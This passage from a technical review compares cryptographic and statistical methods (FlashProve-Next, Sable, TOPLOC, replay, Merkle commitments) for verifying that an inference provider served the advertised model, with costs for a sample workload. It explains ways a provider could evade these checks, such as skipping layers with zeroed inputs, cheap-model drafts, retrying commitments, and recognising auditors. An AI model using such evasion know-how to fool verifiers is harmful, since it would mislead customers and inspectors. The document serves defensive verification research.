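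FlashProve-Next never refuses an honest reply for numerical reasons, provided the GPU software follows its rounding contract. Song found that a default setting in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, broke the contract by letting NVIDIA's library store partial sums in BF16. On one small model, 2,268 of 3,024 rows in certain prefill operations exceeded the contract's bound, by up to 31 times. Turning the setting off and computing token scores in FP32 slowed the server by 1.2% to 2.7%.

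With those partial sums in FP32, none of 392,928 blocks from two small models failed. Later tests on five models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, produced no false rejections among 1.85 million blocks of matrix products and expert sub-networks, or among 1.96 million rows from other operations. If the blocks were independent, the result for the 1.85 million blocks would rule out failure rates above about 1.6 per million. A default proof checks at least 210 blocks, so the tests alone can't rule out a failure in one of every 3,000 proofs. Song's target is one in a million, and meeting it depends on the contract being correct.

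The bounds are still narrow enough to detect coarser arithmetic. Song simulated FP8 and 4-bit versions of a small model, and every quantized matrix product fell outside its bound. The largest error in a failing block was typically at least 55 times the limit. This is a considerable improvement over TOPLOC, whose fixed thresholds make FP8 hard to detect. However, Song has not tested cheating with real FP8 hardware or with the more careful quantization methods that providers often use.

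### What the default settings guarantee

FlashProve-Next divides its checks into three classes: computation on the prompt, computation for generated tokens, and the choice of tokens. It needs separate classes because a prompt can be much longer than the reply. With 10,000 prompt tokens and 500 generated ones, a provider could compute the whole reply with a smaller model and falsify only about 5% of the total computation.

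By default, the guarantee covers only replies in which at least half of the computation in some class is wrong, with each operation weighted by how much computation it takes. Each class needs 105 random checks, so three classes need 315. If half of a class is wrong, all 105 of its checks pass with probability 2<sup>-105</sup>. The provider can keep changing its commitment until the hash selects blocks that pass, but even 2<sup>64</sup> attempts would give it only a 2<sup>-41</sup> chance of success. Detecting smaller shares of wrong computation takes more checks, and Song expects proving time to grow roughly in proportion.

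| Smallest wrong share covered | Total checks | Estimated proving time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 315 | 1× |
| 30% | 615 | 1.95× |
| 20% | 981 | 3.1× |
| 10% | 2,073 | 6.6× |

The guarantee allows a provider to skip just under half of the computation in a class on every reply and still be accepted, as Song writes, but the checks themselves are stricter. By the usual spot-check formula, a reply with 49% of one class wrong would pass about once in 2<sup>102</sup> attempts. The main weakness is smaller cheats. With 10% wrong, an attempt succeeds about once in 64,000, so the provider could probably find a passing commitment within seconds. With 20% wrong, it would need about 15 billion attempts, which might cost more than the cheating saves.

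A customer can prevent these retries by sending a random seed only after receiving the commitment. Song's version for this case makes only 51 checks per class. Its stated error is higher, at 2<sup>-20</sup>, but it is better at catching small amounts of cheating. With a single attempt, a provider would pass 0.5% of the time if 10% of a class were wrong, and 60% of the time if 1% were wrong.

The token threshold matters for replies drafted by a cheaper model, because a good draft breaks the sampling rule at far fewer than half of the positions and so falls outside the default guarantee. Song argues that producing a valid recording afterwards takes at least as much work as honest inference, but prefilling the finished draft is several times as fast as decoding. With the customer's seed, a draft with 8% of its tokens wrong would still fail about 98.6% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues measured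 roughly that error rate for 4-bit weights.

Song also found a way to pass the checks without doing the work. A matrix multiplied by a vector of zeros gives zeros, so a provider could skip layers and record zeros as their inputs. Skipping every other layer this way saved 38% of the computation, but only 0.011% of the computation looked wrong. FlashProve-Next now also checks up to three earlier stages that feed into a selected block. Song gives the share that looks wrong after this change as 38% in one place and 98.7% in another, and the default guarantee would cover only the second figure.

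A provider could still use a more extreme version of the trick. In an 80-layer model, it could replace the earlier tokens' activations with zeros after the sixth layer and save 92% of the computation on those tokens, while only about 4% would count as wrong. Song calls this cheat "exotic", leaves it outside the system's scope, and has not measured how much it would damage the replies.

In long texts, a provider could also ignore tokens that receive very little attention, because the effect is smaller than the permitted rounding error. With perfect knowledge of which tokens to ignore, it could save 12% to 15% of the computation at 4,096 tokens and 52% to 55% at 32,768. Recording one more number per attention head and token reduces these savings to 6% to 8% and 33% to 37%, respectively. A real provider would probably save less, since it would have to guess which tokens are unimportant.

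### Measured times and open parts

The full set of 315 checks has been practical only for a very small model. Proving a 152-token text from Qwen3-0.6B took 3,878 seconds on a consumer GPU, about 1,000 times as long as running the model. The proof was 150 MB and took 12 seconds to check. A newer version of the prover, with 153 checks and a larger GPU, took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as running the model. Its proof was 8 MiB and took 10.8 seconds to check.

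Sable needs less than a sixth of that time for a model more than 50 times as large. However, FlashProve-Next proves only selected blocks, so its proving work should grow more slowly as the text gets longer. Song estimates that a 32,000-token text from the same small model would require 5.2 to 6.6 billion committed numbers, compared with 5.25 billion in the 3,878-second proof. The largest model with a complete reply proof is Qwen3-4B, whose proof took 273 seconds with only six checks. Song also reports a 1.49-second proof for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but it covers only 64 pieces of matrix multiplication, reveals their weights, and is not linked to the reply.

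The effect on live service depends on the workload. Recording the tensors of Qwen3-4B slowed the server by 1.15% for a single short request and by 13% for eight requests of 8,192 tokens. Song's claim that the provider's serving software stays unmodified is slightly overstated. Besides the changes to rounding, the provider must adopt FlashProve-Next's sampling rule, which slowed decoding by 3.8% to 7.2% in tests on a small model, and it cannot use the usual form of speculative decoding.

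Song lists several unfinished parts. The newer prover still lacks a complete proof of zero knowledge and a full analysis of its commitment's errors. Nobody has proved rounding bounds for the recurrent layers that some models use in place of attention. The system can't yet fully hide which type of architecture a provider uses, and proving complete replies from closed models with 30 billion or more parameters is still a goal. For now, Song suggests proving a random sample of at most 1% of replies, so that proving takes less total time than serving.

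### Reproducing BF16 and FP32 exactly

A proof could avoid rounding bounds by reproducing every floating-point operation bit for bit, but this would take a large number of equations. Yoon and colleagues estimate that simulating floating-point arithmetic could make a proof more than 1,200 times slower than one that uses a suitable integer model.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes limiting that work to random samples. The design is for training rather than inference, and uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine (a proof system that can run ordinary programs) with specialised equations for BF16 and FP32 operations.

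Before training, the developer commits to the architecture, the data and the starting weights. At every step, its GPUs hash six tensors per layer. A separate device records the messages between machines so that the developer can't invent a training run. An auditor later picks a step, and the developer reloads the weights saved for it, repeats the computation on its GPUs, and gives the resulting tensors to the virtual machine as secret inputs. The virtual machine checks them against the hashes and recomputes randomly chosen entries.

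The repeated computation must match the original exactly, so the developer has to use kernels that always add numbers in the same order. These kernels slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 GPUs by 1.6% to 8.2%. Reading the tensors for hashing added 0.2%, and a test program that also combined their values added 1.6% to 3.3%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that an optimised version would add 0.5% to 1.5%. Splitting individual layers across GPUs is harder, because the settings that make communication repeatable reduce its bandwidth by 64% to 89%.

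For a model with 405 billion parameters, saving the weights takes 810 GB per step, or 81 TB for the last 100 steps. The researchers estimate the total overhead at about 2% to 10% of the training cost, not counting the proofs. They have not yet measured whether the complete design meets its targets, and they expect a deployable prototype to take about three years.

Using the same approach for inference would require equations that exactly match the rounding of the provider's kernels. Cankaya's program for imitating GPU arithmetic shows this is possible for some kernels, though not yet for all.

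## The same workload costed under each approach

Suppose a provider answers 10,000 requests a day with Qwen2.5-32B, and each request has a prompt of 3,584 tokens and a reply of 512. That makes 4,096 tokens per request and 40.96 million a day, including 5.12 million in replies. The model has 64 layers and a width of 5,120, and each activation takes two bytes.

Serving these requests costs about $18 a day at Solberg's rental rate of $2.50 per GPU-hour, which all the prices below also assume. In Solberg's tests on one RTX PRO 6000, SGLang ran the 16-bit model at 195.5 reply tokens a second, including time spent processing prompts, on requests slightly longer than these. At that speed, each request takes 2.6 seconds of GPU time and a day's requests take 7.3 GPU-hours. An 8-bit version would need 3.9 GPU-hours a day, which would cost just under $10.

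### Recordings and fingerprints

Recording the last hidden state of every token takes

$$40{,}960{,}000 \times 5{,}120 \times 2 \approx 4.19\times10^{11}\ \text{bytes} = 419\ \text{GB}$$

a day, and recording the output of all 64 layers takes

$$419\ \text{GB} \times 64 \approx 27\ \text{TB}$$

The larger recording would nearly fill a 28 TB disk every day. Sending a day's recording at one gigabit per second would take two and a half days, so the verifier would have to work where the data is stored. Adding the queries, keys, values, attention outputs and feed-forward activations would raise the total to about 526 TB, mainly because the feed-forward tensors in this model are 27,648 numbers wide.

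Nobody has published the recording time for this model. Yu and colleagues measured an average slowdown of about 6% for smaller models in live serving. The same slowdown here would add 26 minutes of GPU time a day, or about $1.

TOPLOC's fingerprints take 258 bytes per 32 tokens. Covering every token would therefore take

$$\frac{40{,}960{,}000}{32} \times 258 \approx 330\ \text{MB}$$

In their tests, Ong and colleagues made one fingerprint for each prompt and the rest from the reply. Doing the same here would produce 17 fingerprints per request, or 44 MB a day. They measured 0.26 milliseconds per reply token on Llama 2 13B, which has the same width, so making the fingerprints should take about 22 minutes a day. Most of that work can run on the CPU while the GPU keeps serving.

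The verifier's cost is about the same whichever of these records it receives, because it has to recompute the activations either way. Solberg's 16-bit baseline takes 0.72 seconds to prefill 4,096 tokens, so checking every request takes 2 GPU-hours, or $5, whether the provider supplies 27 TB or 44 MB. A fingerprint saves storage and network traffic, but the verifier still needs a GPU that can hold 65 GB of weights.

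### Replay and Merkle commitments

Replay from seeds needs even less data, 80 KB a day at eight bytes per seed. Every approach also needs the text, which takes up about 164 MB at four bytes per token. In the token check by Karvonen and colleagues, the verifier runs the same prefill as for a fingerprint, so checking everything also costs $5. A bit-for-bit replay repeats the decode passes, so it would take about as long as serving the requests, 7.3 GPU-hours.

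A provider that uses Merkle commitments sends one 32-byte root per request, or 320 KB a day, but has to keep the tensors until the verifier chooses what to open. A model with 64 layers has 65 boundaries, and storing the tensors at all of them again takes about 27 TB. Storing only every fourth boundary would reduce this to 7 TB, but the provider would have to recompute the others exactly when challenged.

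Anchuri and colleagues committed to about 201 MB of activations in 5.8 milliseconds. At that speed, hashing 27 TB would take 13 minutes. This is a rough estimate, since they used a consumer graphics card and much smaller tensors.

Opening one random layer means sending its input and output at all 4,096 positions, or 84 MB per request. If the verifier did this for every request, it would receive 839 GB a day, twice as much as the whole recording of the last layer. But running one of the 64 layers takes only about 11 milliseconds per request, or two minutes for the whole day, and the verifier needs only about 1 GB of weights at a time.

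The polynomial commitments of Baser and colleagues take 0.97% of the inference time of a single request running alone. The provider spent 98.6 milliseconds computing the commitments for 512 tokens of Llama 2 13B. If that time grows in proportion to the number of activations, they would take 1.3 seconds per request in this workload, or 3.5 GPU-hours a day. That is almost half the GPU time needed to serve the requests in large batches.

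### Cryptographic proofs

A Sable proof of one 4,096-token sequence takes 92.5 seconds and 134.8 MiB, or 141 MB. For the whole day this gives

$$10{,}000 \times 92.5\ \text{s} = 925{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 257\ \text{GPU-hours} \approx \$640$$

$$10{,}000 \times 141\ \text{MB} \approx 1.4\ \text{TB}$$

The provider would need eleven GPUs running around the clock to prove what one GPU can serve in less than eight hours. Solberg's tests used shorter replies, but this should hardly affect the estimate.

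Proving four sequences together reduces the total to 176 GPU-hours, $440 and 0.63 TB. However, the verifier of a combined proof needs all four prompts and replies. Solberg therefore limits such batches to requests from one customer, or to proofs checked by an auditor who is allowed to see all the prompts and replies.

The verifier needs no GPU. Checking 10,000 separate proofs takes 52 hours on one processor core, so three cores could keep up. With proofs in groups of four, it takes 19 hours.

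### The approaches side by side

The table assumes the verifier checks every request. Provider time excludes the 7.3 GPU-hours of serving. Most figures are estimates scaled from smaller models, but the Sable figures come from this model. Every approach requires the full prompt, including any hidden instructions.

| Approach | Stored per day | Provider time | Verifier time | Weights needed | Guarantee | Cheats that can pass |
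|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay from seeds | 80 KB | almost none | 2 GPU-hours | all | statistical | small changes to a few replies |
| TOPLOC | 44–330 MB | 22 minutes | 2 GPU-hours | all | statistical | cheap drafts, some 8-bit arithmetic, light fine-tuning |
| Last-layer recording | 419 GB | under 26 minutes | 2 GPU-hours | all | statistical | cheap drafts, changes within the tolerance |
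| All-layer recording | 27 TB | about 26 minutes | 2 GPU-hours | all | statistical | cheap drafts, changes within the tolerance |
| Merkle root, one layer opened | 27 TB | about 39 minutes | 2 GPU-minutes | one layer at a time | statistical | cheap drafts, false layers that stay closed |
| Sable | 1.4 TB | 257 GPU-hours | 52 core-hours | none | cryptographic | refusing to answer |

"Cheap drafts" are a smaller model's replies, submitted with genuine activations from the advertised model. Sable prevents them, but it cannot force a provider to answer. At a temperature above zero, the provider could keep refusing a request until the customer's random number gives a seed the provider prefers. Solberg suggests that customers count refusals for each prompt.

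The amount of data is a poor guide to the strength of the guarantee. A Sable proof is more than three times as large as the last hidden states of the same text, which take up 42 MB and show only how the computation ended. The proof covers about 83 billion intermediate numbers, which would take up 332 GB if the provider stored them at four bytes each.

A cryptographic proof can also be small. zkLLM's proof for Llama 2 13B was 0.19 MB, so 10,000 proofs of that size would total 1.9 GB. But at the speed Solberg calculates for zkLLM, proving this workload would take more than 11,000 hours on the older GPU zkLLM used.

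The $640 buys proofs of Sable's integer model only. A customer who insists on the 16-bit original cannot buy this guarantee at any price.

### Checking 1% of the replies

Suppose that at the end of the day the verifier picks 100 replies at random. The provider must send its fingerprints, or hashes of its recordings, before then.

| Approach | Data sent | Provider time | Verifier time |
|---|---|---|---|
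| Replay from seeds | under 2 MB | almost none | 72 GPU-seconds |
| TOPLOC | 44–330 MB | 22 minutes | 72 GPU-seconds |
| Last-layer recording | 4.2 GB | under 26 minutes | 72 GPU-seconds |
| All-layer recording | 268 GB | about 26 minutes | 72 GPU-seconds |
| Merkle root, one layer opened | 8.4 GB | about 39 minutes | about 1 GPU-second |
| Sable | 14 GB | 2.6 GPU-hours | 31 core-minutes |

When the verifier recomputes the whole model, sampling cuts its cost from $5 to $0.05. In practice, loading 65 GB of weights may take longer than the checks. A provider that records activations saves much less, since it still has to record every request and keep the data until it knows which requests the verifier has chosen.

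Sable benefits the most from sampling because the provider can produce the proofs after the selection. Sampling cuts the proving bill from $640 to $6.40, but it doesn't change the cost of serving an integer model. By Solberg's timings, the integer model needs 6.7 GPU-hours a day, compared with 3.9 for the 8-bit version. A provider who would otherwise serve the 8-bit version therefore pays about $7 a day more to serve the integer model, which is slightly more than the proofs cost.

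### Catching a provider that cheats on 5% of replies

If the provider cheats on 500 of the 10,000 replies and every check is reliable, 100 random checks find at least one of them with probability

$$1-0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

The provider gains little by taking this risk, because cheating on 5% of replies saves at most 5% of the serving cost, or 91 cents a day.

The number of checks matters more than the percentage of replies checked. A hundred checks would detect cheating almost as reliably on a service with ten million replies a day, if the provider cheated at the same rate. A small customer who checks one reply a day would need 59 days for a 95% chance of catching the provider. With Sable, those 59 proofs would cost $3.80.

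If a check catches only a share $d$ of the false replies it examines, the chance falls to $1-(1-0.05d)^{100}$.

| Cheat on 5% of replies | Check | Chance per false reply | Chance in 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any false output | Sable | almost 100% | 99.4% |
| 4-bit arithmetic | TOPLOC | 62% | 95.7% |
| Half the layers false | one layer opened | 50% | 92.0% |
| One of 64 layers false | one layer opened | 1.6% | 7.5% |
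| Draft from a cheaper model | TOPLOC | almost 0% | almost 0% |

The 62% comes from Baser and colleagues' tests on other models, so the second row is only a guide. More sampling would not help in the last row, because the method cannot detect that cheat even if it checks all 10,000 replies.

False alarms complicate statistical checks. If a test wrongly rejects 1% of honest replies, 100 checks a day will produce at least one false alarm on 63% of days. The verifier could raise the alarm only after four failures in a day. It would then accuse an honest provider on about 2% of days. It would catch a provider that cheats on 5% of replies on about 85% of days, assuming the test never misses a false reply. Auditing for several days would improve both rates.

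Token-DiFR also needs about 400 times as many tokens when a provider cheats on only one reply in twenty, because it averages its scores. Detecting 4-bit weights in the hardest model that Karvonen and colleagues tested would then take about 400,000 tokens instead of 1,000. A 1% sample yields only 51,200 reply tokens a day, so collecting enough would take eight days. Detecting an 8-bit key-value cache would take about 4 million tokens, most of a full day's replies. Replaying everything costs only $5, so a verifier worried about such small changes may prefer that to sampling.

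A proof can also cover only a sample of the computation. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the provider commits to the boundaries between 47 parts of the computation, then proves the first and last parts and a random selection of the others. With TinyLlama, a small model, and a text of at most eight tokens, proving five random parts took 22% as long as proving all 47. The proof was 6.8% as large, and checking it took 1.7 seconds instead of 17.7.

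For the same proving time, the provider could instead prove 22% of its replies completely. Complete proofs are better at detecting small alterations, while partial proofs are better at detecting cheating that saves a lot of computation. If each false reply contains one false part, checking five parts chosen at random from the 45 candidates detects 11% of false replies, while completely proving 22% of replies detects 22%. If half the parts are false, the partial proofs detect 97% of false replies and the complete proofs still detect 22%.

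### A user of open weights

A user who has the weights and a suitable GPU should usually rerun a sample of replies with the same seeds. This costs the provider almost nothing and catches replies drafted by a cheaper model, which recordings and TOPLOC miss. The projected activations that Karvonen and colleagues propose would make it easier to detect small changes in a single reply. These would add 37 MB a day at 7.25 bytes per reply token, which worked well across different GPU types in the paper's hardest test.

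If the provider won't share its seeds, the user can still send prompts at temperature 0, though the provider may treat those requests differently. Checking everything makes less sense for this user, because it costs more than a quarter as much as running the model independently.

If the provider serves an integer model, this user can replay all 10,000 requests exactly for under $9, since Solberg's program prefills 4,096 tokens in 1.24 seconds. Sable proofs of the same requests cost $640 and are worth buying mainly for users who have no GPU or who need evidence that a third party can check without one. Proving a random sample would be enough for most of these users.

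### A customer of a closed API

A customer of a closed model can't recompute anything, which rules out replay, fingerprints and recordings. Sable is also unsuitable, because its proofs leak the weights and the customer can't check a proof without seeing the provider's system prompt.

This customer needs a zero-knowledge proof, and FlashProve is the closest fit. Anthropic mentions routing services that secretly substitute a cheaper model, and attackers who alter the text before it reaches the customer. A proof from the original developer would let the customer detect both.

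FlashProve can't yet handle this workload, because it accepts at most 1,024 tokens and by default checks only one of them. If its published speed held for a model of this size and longer texts, proving one token for each of the day's requests would take about 207 hours on an H100. Doing so for a 1% sample of the requests would take about two hours.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes another arrangement, in which an auditor acts for many customers. The provider commits to its full-precision model, serves requests normally and logs the scores used to choose each token. The auditor sends requests that look like an ordinary user's. As soon as it has the replies, it identifies itself and demands a cryptographic proof based on the logged scores.

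The log takes about 1 KB per token even for the largest open models, so the replies here would need at most 5 GB a day. The provider needs to prove only the auditor's requests, so 100 audits a day would again give a 99.4% chance of catching a provider that cheats on 5% of replies, if each audit is reliable. That chance disappears if the provider can recognise the auditor before replying.

Until such a service exists, a customer has to rely on an auditor who can see the weights, on trusted hardware, or on statistical tests of the replies.

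### An inspector with access to the weights

An inspector can combine several methods, because the provider has to cooperate and the data can stay on the provider's premises. A sensible minimum is to record the seeds, the software settings, the batch size of every pass, and a hash of each request's last hidden state. The hashes come to 320 KB a day. The inspector can then replay a random sample exactly, using Cankaya's method.

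The cost of this check depends on whether the 100 sampled replies can share batches. If they can, replaying them takes about four minutes of GPU time. If each needs its own batch of 32, filled with dummy requests to reproduce the original rounding, replaying them could take up to 2.3 GPU-hours, or almost $6. Exact replay of scattered requests may therefore cost nearly as much as proving the same number with Sable, but replay works on the model that the provider actually served.

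Recording all the layers shows where two computations diverge, so it is worth the 27 TB mainly when the inspector expects disputes. The provider can delete each day's data after the check. Opening random layers is useful if the inspector's trusted computer is too small for the whole model, but this method can't detect drafts made with less computation.

Some inspectors will not have access to the model's weights. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development, and a government might want to check a foreign company that refuses to show its model. The government would be in much the same position as a customer of a closed API, except that it may be able to make the provider keep records and produce proofs.
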